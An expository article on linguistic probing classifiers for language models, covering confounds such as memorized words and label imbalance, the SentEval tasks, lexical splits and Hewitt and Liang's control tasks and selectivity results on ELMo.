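# Do linguistic probing results survive controlled changes to the probing data?

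## What a probing classifier measures and how its score can mislead

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that predicts a linguistic property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the vectors that a neural network computes while it processes text. Researchers who study language models began using probes in the mid-2010s because each vector is a list of several hundred numbers, and people can't tell what information it contains by reading it. If a probe can predict the property from the vectors, researchers usually conclude that the network has learned something about that property.

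A probe is itself trained on a particular set of labelled sentences. Changing the sentences or the labels can therefore change its score, even when the network under study stays the same.

### From a sentence to a score

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer makes two additions at every position. An attention step brings in information from other positions, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each vector on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, give the arithmetic, which with a rescaling step left out comes to

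h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) stands for the vectors after layer ℓ. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in every sentence, and the vectors for a river bank and a savings bank drift apart as the layers add context. But the layers only ever add, so the starting vector remains one term of the sum all the way up. The vector or vectors that a network computes for a word or sentence at a given layer are its representation at that layer.

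Much of the evidence on probing concerns two older models, ELMo and BERT, both from 2018. ELMo combines two recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and keep a memory of what they have read. One reads the sentence forwards and the other reads it backwards. BERT is a transformer trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. GPT-style models, the family behind today's chat assistants, are transformers trained to predict each next word from the words before it.

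Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, the standard review of the method, describes how an experimenter runs sentences through a trained model and stores the representations from one layer. With the model's weights frozen, a second classifier, the probe, learns to map these vectors to gold labels, the true annotated values of the property. The experimenter then reports the probe's accuracy on labelled sentences held out of its training. Belinkov writes this score as a function of the probe, the model, the data used to train the model, and the probing dataset, meaning the sentences and labels used to train and test the probe. The score can therefore mislead readers who treat it as a fact about the model alone.

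The simplest probe is linear. It computes softmax(Ah + b), where Ah + b gives each label a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector h, plus a constant, and softmax turns these sums into probabilities. An MLP probe adds a hidden layer and computes softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where g sets negative numbers to zero. This lets it respond to combinations of features that no single weighted sum can pick out. With 45 labels and vectors of 768 numbers, as in the smaller of BERT's original versions, a linear probe has about 35,000 weights, while an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units has more than 800,000.

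The labels usually come from a treebank, a collection of sentences that annotators have analysed grammatically. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) uses the newspaper portion of the Penn Treebank, the best-known treebank for English, for its probes. This portion has about 50,000 sentences and 45 part-of-speech tags. The tags are finer than the categories taught in school. In "The keys to the cabinet are here", "keys" is a plural noun (NNS), "cabinet" a singular noun (NN) and "are" a present-tense verb (VBP). A dependency tree links every word except the root to the word it depends on. Here the root is "are", "keys" depends on "are", "to" on "keys", "cabinet" on "to", and the second "the" on "cabinet". The depth of the tree is the length of the longest chain down from the root, which is four steps in this sentence.

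Accuracy is a suitable score for tags, but for numerical properties such as tree depth, researchers often report the correlation between predicted and true values. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank, so it measures only how well the probe orders the items. With n items and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's predicted and true ranks. A probe that predicts depths of 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4 for trees of depth 3, 5 and 9 has a perfect Spearman correlation of 1, even though it underestimates the second depth by 2.7 and the third by 6.6.

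### From the score to a claim about the model

Belinkov traces the method to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016 others applied the idea to translation systems, sentence vectors and image-recognition networks. The name "diagnostic classifier" comes from a 2016 workshop paper that grew into *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' ...* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017). Their recurrent network read bracketed sums such as "(5 − ((2 − 3) + 7))" one symbol at a time and learned to output the answer. To find out how, Hupkes and colleagues tested two hypotheses. A network that works out each bracket separately should hold −1 after reading the 3, and one that keeps a running total should hold 6. Linear probes recovered the running total far better than the separate bracket values, with Pearson correlations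 of 0.95 and 0.52 on sums of nine numbers. Probing is most persuasive when, as here, it compares two definite hypotheses on the same vectors.

Most later work on natural language tested one property at a time and drew a more general conclusion. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten probing tasks, one of which asks whether the subject of a sentence's main clause is singular or plural. For verb tense, they reasoned that if the classifier succeeds, the network is "storing readable tense information into the embeddings it creates".

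In "The keys to the cabinet are here", the verb must be "are" because "keys" is plural, even though the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular. A model that reliably predicts "are" rather than "is" must somehow carry the subject's number past "cabinet" to the verb. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that models are generally good at this, though they get worse as the distance between subject and verb grows. So a researcher trains a probe on many sentences to predict the subject's number from the model's vectors, finds high accuracy on new sentences, and concludes that the model encodes subject number.

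### Five rival explanations of a high score

A probe may score well simply because it has memorized words. "Keys" is plural wherever it occurs, so a probe that meets it in training can store the pairing and repeat it in the test. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives a part-of-speech example, in which a probe learns that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb" without using the word's role in the sentence. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, imagine a probe that reaches 85% on grammatical category. Many words occur almost exclusively in one category, so the 85% may reflect only word identity. Their own experiment suggests that word identity may not explain everything, at least for BERT. They reversed the usual direction by predicting BERT's vectors from features of the text, and the prediction got worse when they dropped the syntactic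 features, even with the lexical ones still in place. Ordinary probes have two common controls for memorization. A lexical split keeps the words that carry the label in training out of the test set. A control task gives every word type (distinct word form) a random label that a probe can only memorize, and the gap between real and control accuracy is the probe's selectivity.

Removing memorized words still leaves other cues to the label. Conneau and colleagues made sure that no subject noun in the test set had been a subject noun in training. A classifier given only which words each sentence contained, with no access to any network, still got subject number right 68.9% of the time, against 50% by chance. It could do this because nouns in a sentence tend to agree in number. In 75.9% of the test sentences, the subject's number was also the majority number of the whole sentence. Sentences like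 the one about the keys, where counting plurals does not give the subject's number, are the minority. Conneau and colleagues attribute this agreement to the natural redundancy of language and decline to call it a confound. Either way, a probe can score above chance even if the model has not identified the subject.

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) give a cleaner example in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*. They gave an MLP probe a sentence vector and two words from the sentence and asked which word came first. One of their sentence vectors was a plain average of word vectors, which is the same for any word order, but the probe was still right 70% of the time. When they gave the probe only the two words, accuracy fell by about three points. The probe had learned which words usually precede others in English. When they shuffled the words of every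 sentence, accuracy dropped to chance.

The problem persists with better models. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) finds that probes for language proficiency, trained on vectors from recent Qwen models, tend to rely on the language and topic of the text. The remedies for a confound all change the data, by sampling sentences so that the confound no longer varies with the label, reversing the correlation between the two from training to test, or replacing the content words so that only the grammar is left.

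A third possibility is that the information is real but does not come from what the model learned. A word's starting vector may already contain its grammatical number or its usual part of speech, and since a transformer's layers add to that vector, a probe on layer 10 may be detecting something that was there at layer 0. Even a network with random weights mixes neighbouring words into each vector, and a probe can exploit the mixture. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of this information is available without training the network. A text-only classifier, like the one that scored 68.9%, shows how well the words alone predict the label.

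A probe may also score well by computing the answer itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) notes that if a representation preserves its input without loss, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough labelled examples can learn any task from it. In the extreme case, the probe is a parser and would parse the raw text just as well. Hupkes and colleagues used linear probes for this reason, because they wanted a probe that read out a value without doing complex computation of its own. Belinkov, however, reports the view of Pimentel and colleagues (2020) that estimating how much information a representation holds requires the most powerful probe available, since a weak one can only underestimate it. The two approaches measure different things, because the information in a representation is distinct from the ease of extracting it, as *Probe with Participation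 Trophies* (2026) observes. Later methods measure ease of extraction directly, by counting the bits a probe needs to transmit the labels or by defining information relative to a stated family of probes.

Finally, a probe may easily read a property from a model's vectors even though the property plays no part in what the model does. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this distinction between the availability of information and its causal use as well established. Changing the probe cannot show whether the model uses the property. Researchers have to either intervene on the model, by erasing or altering the property in its vectors and observing the output, or train models on data in which the property never varies and so cannot help the model.

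### Why a low score proves little

Early papers also drew conclusions from low accuracy. Hupkes and colleagues wrote that it suggests the information is not in the hidden state. Adi and colleagues made a similar but more cautious claim, that the information is not encoded, or at least not in a useful way.

A low probing score doesn't show that a model has lost the information. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) trained a single probe to predict the verb's number (singular or plural) from a recurrent language model's vectors at every word of sentences with five words between subject and verb. Accuracy was best at or just after the subject and the verb and poor in between. Yet the model still chose the right verb form in most sentences, so it must have kept the number somewhere. Giulianelli and colleagues then trained a separate probe for each position and tested it at all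 the others. Where the model got the verb right, probes from the middle positions worked well on one another's vectors, but the probe from the subject position transferred poorly. The model had encoded the number in a different form after the subject, and the single probe had largely missed it.

A linear probe can also fail because the vectors encode the property nonlinearly. Suppose a noun is plural exactly when two numbers in its vector have the same sign. The vector then completely determines the answer, but a linear probe does little better than guessing. Nonlinear encoding may explain a result from Hewitt and Liang, who trained probes on ELMo's vectors to predict which word each word depends on. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, reached 89.0% accuracy, and an MLP with one hidden layer reached 92.3%. They conclude that the vectors contain some information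 about syntactic trees that a bilinear probe cannot extract. The extra three points could also come from computation the MLP does itself, and the accuracies alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Label errors also limit a probe's score. Conneau and colleagues took their labels from an automatic parser, and when one of them checked the subject-number labels of 200 test sentences by hand, 88% were right. A probe with accuracy in the high eighties may therefore have little room to improve. Barez and colleagues list "not encoded, because accuracy was low" among the improper uses of probing.

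### The dispute that began in 2018

Zhang and Bowman compared training objectives, using an untrained network as a baseline. When they trained the probe on all the labelled data, its part-of-speech accuracy on the untrained network was within three points of its accuracy on the best trained model. When they cut the probe's training data to 1%, accuracy on the untrained network fell far behind. The networks were the same in both cases, so the apparent benefit of training them grew only because the probe had less data.

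Hewitt and Liang turned this kind of worry into a general criticism the following year. Alain and Bengio, who introduced probes for image-recognition networks in 2016, had compared them to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang instead compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Others soon proposed better controls and measures. Belinkov, who reviewed these proposals in 2021, advises researchers to choose controls that fit the claim they want to make, and notes that hardly anyone had studied how the size and composition of the probing dataset affect the result.

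Control probes remain in use, in altered form, on much larger models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Transplants from earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore assigns a random label to each position, as Hewitt and Liang did to each word. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperform this control.

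## How the choice of sentences and labels changes a probing score

Building a probing dataset involves choosing sentences, deciding how many of each label to include, and dividing the sentences between training and testing. These choices can change a probing score by tens of points.

### The ten SentEval tasks

Conneau and colleagues made many of these choices deliberately. Their ten tasks became a standard test suite as part of SentEval, a toolkit for evaluating sentence vectors. The sentences come from a corpus of books and are 5 to 28 words long. Each task has 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 for testing. The probe receives one vector for each whole sentence.

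In the table, "words only" is the accuracy of a text-only classifier. "Encoder" is the accuracy of an MLP probe on vectors from a recurrent network trained to translate English into German. "Ceiling" estimates the best achievable score. Where the labels come from an automatic parser, the ceiling is the parser's accuracy in a hand check like the one for subject number. Where Conneau and colleagues altered the sentences, the ceiling is the accuracy of human judges.

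| Task | What the probe has to predict | Words only | Encoder | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SentLen | Sentence length, in six bins | 22.7% | 79.9% | 100% |
| WC | Which of 1,000 mid-frequency words the sentence contains | 97.8% | 56.0% | 100% |
| TreeDepth | Depth of the parse tree, from 5 to 12 | 24.1% | 52.3% | 84.0% |
| TopConst | The sequence of phrases at the top of the tree | 41.9% | 82.2% | 84.0% |
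| BShift | Intact, or with two adjacent words swapped | 49.5% | 72.1% | 98.0% |
| Tense | Main verb in the present or the past | 77.7% | 90.5% | 85.0% |
| SubjNum | Subject singular or plural | 68.9% | 90.9% | 88.0% |
| ObjNum | Object singular or plural | 64.0% | 89.5% | 86.5% |
| SOMO | Intact, or with one noun or verb replaced | 38.0% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| CoordInv | Intact, or with its two clauses in reverse order | 50.5% | 76.2% | 85.0% |

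For tense and the two number tasks, Conneau and colleagues used a lexical split. Tree depth, here a count of nested phrases, normally rises with sentence length, so they sampled sentences to break this link. A classifier given only sentence length scores 18.1% on tree depth, about the same as the 17.9% from always guessing the most common of the eight depths. Length still helps a little in predicting tense, where length alone gives 56.5% accuracy against 50% by chance. It is a far stronger cue in some other datasets, including the Italian treebank later used to probe BERT.

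The source of the labels can also distort a score. Label errors normally lower it, but they can raise it if the encoder was trained on labels from the same source. Conneau and colleagues trained another encoder to produce parse trees, using the output of the parser that had labelled the probing data. Probes on its vectors reached 95.1% on both number tasks, well above the ceilings of 88.0% and 86.5%. They conclude that the encoder had learned to reproduce the parser's mistakes.

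### Keeping the test words out of training

An invented example shows how a lexical split can lower a probe's score. Suppose a probe only memorizes the tense of each main verb in its training sentences, such as "walked" or "sings". On an ordinary random split, 180 of the 200 test sentences have a main verb that also occurred in training. The probe gets all 180 right and guesses on the other 20, getting about 10 of them right, so its accuracy is about 95%. On a lexical split, none of the main verbs in the test sentences occurred in training, so the probe guesses every time and its accuracy drops to about 50%. A probe that detected some feature common to all past-tense verbs would score about the same on both splits.

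The memorizing probe can still score above chance on real sentences, because they may contain a second verb that was in the training data. In "He stumbled while she laughed", the main verb "stumbled" may be new, but "laughed" may have been in the training data. Suppose 80 of the 200 test sentences contain a familiar second verb, and in 76 of these it has the same tense as the main verb. A probe that relies on the second verb gets those 76 right and guesses half of the other 120 correctly, so it scores 68% on a split designed to hold it at 50%.

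This happens in the actual tense task, much as it does with subject number. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the majority tense of the whole sentence. The words-only classifier reaches 77.7%, and a plain average of word vectors reaches 89.1%. The translation encoder's score of 90.5% is barely higher, so it is weak evidence that the encoder has identified the main verb. A stricter test could keep only the sentences where the main verb's tense differs from the majority tense, but that would leave fewer than 500 of the 10,000 test sentences.

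Lexical splits can also overcorrect and push a score below chance. The words-only classifier scores 38.0% on SOMO, the replaced-word task, where guessing gives 50%. This is probably because Conneau and colleagues never used the same replacement word in both training and testing. A replacement word in the test set therefore appeared in training only where it belonged, so a classifier that counts words learns to associate it with intact sentences.

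Many probing datasets have no lexical split. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 datasets in which a probe labels a word or phrase, or the relation between two of them. They found that a simple lookup in the training data would correctly label 97% of test items for part-of-speech tags in the Penn Treebank and 3% for relations between pairs of nouns.

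They then removed these items from the test sets without retraining the probes. An MLP probe's accuracy on the Penn Treebank tags fell from about 97% to 84% with BERT's vectors, and from about 83% to 49% with vectors from a copy of BERT with random weights. The advantage of the trained network therefore grew from 14 points to 35, because much of the untrained network's high score had come from memorized words. The result did not hold for every task. When a linear probe had to predict whether one Penn Treebank word depends on another, the filtered scores were 64.5% for trained BERT and 63.1% for the random copy. The filtered test set is also made up of words that are new or have several possible labels, so 84% is not an estimate of how well the probe would tag ordinary text.

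### Writing sentences that contain no word cues

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by constructing the sentences themselves. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, proposed this and tried it on a small set of active and passive sentences. Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, built a program that generates thousands of such sentences from 14 nouns and verbs. All the nouns denote people, and any of them can fill any role, so a professor is as likely to help a student as a student is to help a professor.

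In Ettinger and colleagues' semantic-role task, the probe receives a sentence vector and codes for one noun and one verb, and predicts whether the noun performs the action. The professor is the helper in both "the professor helped the student" and "the student was helped by the professor", so word order alone doesn't determine the answer. In the negation task, the probe predicts whether a given verb is negated. Adverbs separate "not" from its verb, as in "not actually helping", so the probe can't rely on the two being adjacent. The test set uses noun–verb pairs, or adverbs, that never appeared in training. Ettinger and colleagues also ran every task on averaged word vectors. If averaged vectors beat chance on a task that requires word order, the dataset must still contain word cues.

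The check succeeded, as averaged vectors scored close to chance on semantic roles (51.3%) and negation (50.9%). They scored 55.0% on a word-order task like the one on which Adi and colleagues had found 70%. Four encoders based on recurrent networks scored 86% to 93% on word order, and three of them scored 97% to 99% on negation. On semantic roles, however, the best score was 63.7%, and one encoder, InferSent, was at chance with 50.1%.

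Even the negation result may partly reflect a shortcut. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the encoders link "not" to the next verb, however many adverbs come between. That rule works for the sentences in their dataset but would fail on "the professor who is not a lawyer slept", where "slept" is the next verb after "not" but is not negated.

Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, applied the same idea to phrases, using BERT and four other transformers. People had rated 3,345 pairs of two-word phrases for similarity, giving "average person" and "ordinary citizen" a score of 0.724 out of 1. Yu and Ettinger measured how closely the models' vectors for each pair pointed in the same direction, and the results agreed well with the human ratings. But similar phrases often share words, which makes their vectors similar whatever the phrases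 mean. To remove this cue, they kept only the 410 pairs made of the same two words in opposite order. People rate "adult female" and "female adult" at 0.812, but "law school" and "school law" at 0.382. On these pairs, the correlation with human ratings was often close to zero.

A trained probe that had to decide whether one phrase paraphrases another gave the same result. Its accuracy was very high on ordinary pairs. In a controlled set of 11,770 pairs, exactly half the words overlapped in every pair, whether or not it was a paraphrase. For example, "communication infrastructure" was paired with "telecommunications infrastructure", which is a paraphrase, and with "data infrastructure", which is not. On this set, accuracy fell to slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

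Controlled data can make a probing score misleadingly low if the model has rarely seen similar sentences. "The scientist that the professors met is dancing" is grammatical but odd, and a low score might reflect the oddness. Ettinger and colleagues tried to limit this by using common words and no more than one relative clause per sentence. InferSent reached 97.2% on negation with sentences of the same artificial kind, so oddness alone can't explain why it scored at chance on semantic roles.

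The objection is stronger against the phrase experiments, because transformers rarely receive two words on their own. When Yu and Ettinger put the phrases into sentences from Wikipedia, correlations on the reversed pairs improved. One measure for the model XLM-RoBERTa rose from zero to the highest value they observed, but this was still below 0.3. However, they found each sentence by searching for the first phrase of a pair, so the second phrase could fit badly when put in the same place.

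Altering a real sentence carries a different risk, that the label will be wrong. One SOMO item replaces "cork" with "onion", so that a character pulls out a "large round onion". The dataset labels the sentence as altered, but a reader has no reason to think so. Later researchers replaced all the content words of real sentences, which makes the sentences much odder.

### What a single word's vector contains about its neighbours

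Researchers often give a probe the vector of just one word, reasoning that the probe can't work out a sentence's grammar from a single word. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, dispute this. They trained small MLP probes to identify a neighbouring word from a given word's vector, with 8,282 words to choose from. On BERT's starting vectors, accuracy was between 6% and 12%. The probes identified the next word 62.3% of the time at layer 3 and the previous word 51.2% of the time at layer 2. The best accuracy was 24.2% for words two positions away and 14.7% for words three away. With ELMo's vectors, accuracy was about 44% for immediate neighbours.

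The vector for "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet" therefore contains a good deal of information about "the" and "to", and a word between them is nearly always a noun. A probe could learn that rule from the labelled examples. Under what Kunz and Kuhlmann call the context-only hypothesis, the probe uses only the identities of the neighbouring words. They argue that researchers should rule this out before claiming that vectors contain linguistic structure, and that none of the usual baselines can rule it out. Control tasks, for instance, test only for memorization.

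The hypothesis also offers another explanation for the well-known finding that part of speech is easiest to read from BERT's lower layers and relations between words from its middle layers. Immediate neighbours are easiest to recover from the lower layers, and words further away are easiest to recover from the middle layers.

Kunz and Kuhlmann show that probes could work this way, but not that they do. The hypothesis is most plausible for part of speech, because the words on either side often determine it. It is less plausible for a dependency between words ten positions apart, since a probe can rarely identify a word even three positions away.

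### How many examples, and which classifier

Kunz and Kuhlmann also varied the amount of training data and found that it can reverse a comparison between layers. Their probe predicted the grammatical relation between two words. It did better on BERT's starting vectors than on layer 6 with up to 1,024 training examples, but worse with more. Simple relations, such as the one between "the" and its noun, are quick to learn from the starting vectors because words are easiest to recognize there. Zhang and Bowman had found that less data favoured a trained network over an untrained one, whereas here it favoured the starting vectors, which contain no context.

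They also joined each of ELMo's starting vectors to an exact copy of itself. The probe then learned faster and, for much of training, scored higher than the probe on ELMo's first contextual layer. Copying a vector adds no information, so the improvement must have come from how the probe learns. This makes it risky to compare vectors of different sizes on small datasets.

Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, tested whether rankings of encoders survive such changes. They scored seven encoders, including averaged word vectors and BERT, on nine English tasks, most of them from SentEval. They used four kinds of classifier and six training sizes from 2,000 to 100,000, and correlated the encoders' scores under one setting with their scores under another. For logistic regression, a linear probe, the correlation between training sizes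 averaged 0.81 but was only 0.50 for the two sizes that agreed least. The choice of classifier could matter even more. Scores from logistic regression correlated with those from an MLP at 0.79 on average, but with those from naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats every feature as independent, at only 0.20.

Some of this instability is noise, since each correlation is calculated from only seven encoders. Eger and colleagues also counted a correlation as zero if its p-value was above 0.2, which lowers the averages. They recommend logistic regression with about 10,000 examples, because its results agreed best with those of the other settings. SentEval's own size of 100,000 was among the least stable. I would not read much into these differences between sizes, because 10,000 and 20,000 are in the middle of the range they tried, and a middle value will tend to agree best with the others.

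The balance of labels also affected the encoders' rankings. Eger and colleagues made one label five or ten times as common as the other in four two-way tasks. In the tasks on swapped words and subject–verb agreement, the encoders' scores still correlated with their scores on balanced data at 0.6 to 0.8. In the tasks on subject number and voice (active or passive), the correlation was typically zero.

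Label imbalance makes accuracy harder to interpret. In one dataset that Ray Choudhury and Kalra examined, the probe predicts whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The correct answer is no for 78% of the test pairs, so a probe that always predicts no scores 78%. When they removed the items that a probe could memorize, linear probes did better on the remaining items, which should have been harder. Once they balanced the labels, accuracy fell as expected.

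Eger and colleagues then used their preferred setting for Turkish, Russian and Georgian, and found that encoder scores in these languages correlated weakly or not at all with the English scores. They take this as a reason to probe in many languages. However, the datasets differed in more than language. The Turkish voice data had six examples of one label for every example of the other, and an imbalance that large had erased the correlation within English.

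The number of examples needed to compare two probes depends mainly on how much their accuracy differs. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, estimated this number by drawing many test sets of a given size and applying McNemar's test to each. The test uses only the sentences that exactly one probe gets right. If the first probe alone is right on b sentences and the second alone on c, the statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. For example, b = 60 and c = 40 give a value of 4, just above the threshold. Zhu and colleagues considered a size large enough if at least 80% of the test sets gave a significant result.

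Zhu and colleagues compared BERT with a copy that they had damaged by training it briefly on scrambled text. The two differed by about 13 points on the swapped-words task, and 256 test sentences were enough to detect the difference. BERT and GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, differed by only about 3 points on tense. For this smaller difference, 1,024 test sentences were too few, but 4,096 were enough. The researchers also compared logistic regression with an MLP on the swapped-words task. Even 16,384 test sentences were too few to detect a difference, and they conclude that there was no real difference.

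They also give a formula for planning the training set from a small pilot study:

N = 8 ln(2|F|/δ) / (R₁ − R₂)²

where R₁ and R₂ are the two pilot accuracies, |F| is the number of different probes that the weights could form, and δ is the accepted chance of error. The difference in accuracy is squared, so the answer depends heavily on the pilot. For BERT and GloVe on tense, the recommended size ranged from 158,315 to 4,600,037 according to which pilot sample they used.

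A more serious problem with the formula is that Zhu and colleagues undercount the possible probes. They assume that each of a linear probe's 769 weights can take 2³² values, and calculate the number of possible probes, |F|, as 2³² × 769. But the weights vary independently, so |F| should be (2³²)⁷⁶⁹. With that figure, the formula would require more than 350 times as much data, which is impractical. The simulations don't depend on the formula and are the better guide.

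### The same problems in newer models

Recent experiments on larger models have the same problems, often with properties that are less purely linguistic. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* describes 345 probes for language proficiency, first tested on a random 20% of the learners' essays. Each collection of essays had its own languages, essay questions and mix of proficiency levels. A random split puts essays from every collection in both the training and test sets, so a probe that only recognizes the collection can score well. Only testing on a collection left out of training can reveal this.

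The language of the data can also change whether probes outperform statistical classifiers that do not use the model's vectors. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) reports probes for question type in seven languages, using vectors from the multilingual model Glot500-m. In English, Japanese and Korean, the probes scored 10 to 20 points higher than the statistical classifiers. In Arabic, the best probe reached 85.7%, while a statistical classifier reached 97.4%.

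A harder test set can strengthen the case for a probe even as it lowers the probe's score. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes that predict which capabilities a user's request calls for, such as acting on the outside world. On the ordinary test set, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all the labels right for 94.0% of requests, and the best text-only classifier did so for 86.0%. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probe fell to 60.5% and the best text-only classifier to 38.6%, so the probe's lead grew from 8 points to about 22. Results for Qwen 3 8B were similar.

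The probes' lead over text-only classifiers can also shrink when the dataset changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports probes that separate harmful requests from harmless ones in four models. It measures them by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. On XSTest, a dataset in which both kinds of request contain alarming words, the probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 and the best text-only classifier scored 0.73. The same classifiers were then tested on OR-Bench, which other researchers had written by a different method. The text-only classifier fell to 0.64 and the probes to between 0.67 and 0.84, with a lead of only 0.03 for the Llama model. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged as harmful 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench requests that sound dangerous but are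 harmless.

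## Control tasks with random labels for each word

A lexical split stops a probe from using memorized words, but it doesn't suit every property. Words like "the" and "of" make up a large part of English text, so a part-of-speech test set without them would no longer resemble English. Hewitt and Liang's 2019 control task keeps the sentences and the split the same, and measures how well the same kind of probe can memorize words when nothing else would help it.

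### How to build a control task

For part-of-speech tagging, the experimenter lists every word type in the treebank and draws one of the 45 tags at random for each. Hewitt and Liang drew the tags in proportion to their real frequency, so that common tags are also common in the control task. Every token of a type then gets that type's label, whatever the sentence. If "keys" draws the label for a past-tense verb, it has that label both in "the keys to the cabinet" and in "she keys in the code", where its real tags are plural noun and present-tense verb. The experimenter trains a new probe of the same design on these labels, with the same vectors and sentences, and tests it on held-out sentences. Then

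selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

Grammar doesn't help a probe predict control labels, because words with similar grammatical roles usually have different random labels. The probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorize its label.

Dependency edges need a different kind of random label. The real task is to pick the position of the word that a given word depends on, and a random position may not exist in every sentence, as with position 20 in a ten-word sentence. Hewitt and Liang therefore assigned each word type one of three rules at random, with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. In "The keys to the cabinet are here", "keys" depends on "are". If "keys" is assigned the last-word rule, the control answer is "here", and in any other sentence it is whichever word comes last. The control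 answers don't form a tree, but they don't have to, because the scoring treats each word separately.

### The highest possible control score

Even a perfect memorizer falls short of 100% on a control task, because some test words never occur in training. Let s be the share of test tokens whose word type occurs in the training data, and g the accuracy of the best guess on the rest. A perfect memorizer gets all of the known tokens right and a fraction g of the others, so

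ceiling = s + (1 − s)g

For tagging, the best guess for a word not seen in training is the most common control label. If s is 0.95 and that label covers 13% of the unknown tokens, the ceiling is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.13, or about 95.7%. For dependencies, guessing any of the three rules is right about a third of the time, so the ceiling is about 96.7%. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give an equivalent formula, 1 − (1 − s)(1 − g), where g is the chance that a guess is right. They point out that a lookup table reaches the ceiling if it returns a word's training label when the word occurred in training, and the most common label otherwise.

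The ceiling on control accuracy puts a lower limit on the selectivity of an accurate probe. The highest control accuracy in Hewitt and Liang's experiments was 95.5%, so their ceiling must have been at least about that high. A tagging probe with 97% real accuracy would therefore have a selectivity of at most 1.5 points if it memorized words perfectly, compared with more than 80 points if it could not memorize anything.

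### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo, using nearly 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank. In the table, the simple probe is linear for tagging and bilinear for dependencies. By default, the MLPs have 1,000 units in each hidden layer. Figures are percentages or differences between percentages. Because of rounding, some selectivities are off by 0.1 from the difference between the accuracies shown.

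| Probe | Tags, real | Tags, control | Selectivity | Dependencies, real | Dependencies, control | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One-layer MLP, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two-layer MLP, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Simple, dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
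| One-layer MLP, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Two-layer MLP, dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| Simple, tuned | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| One-layer MLP, tuned | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Two-layer MLP, tuned | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

The default linear probe and the one-layer MLP have almost the same accuracy on real tags, 97.2% and 97.3%. On random tags, the linear probe reaches 71.2% and the MLP 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP's small gain on real tags may come from its power as a probe. The linear probe also memorizes a lot, probably in part because a few hundred frequent words account for much of any text.

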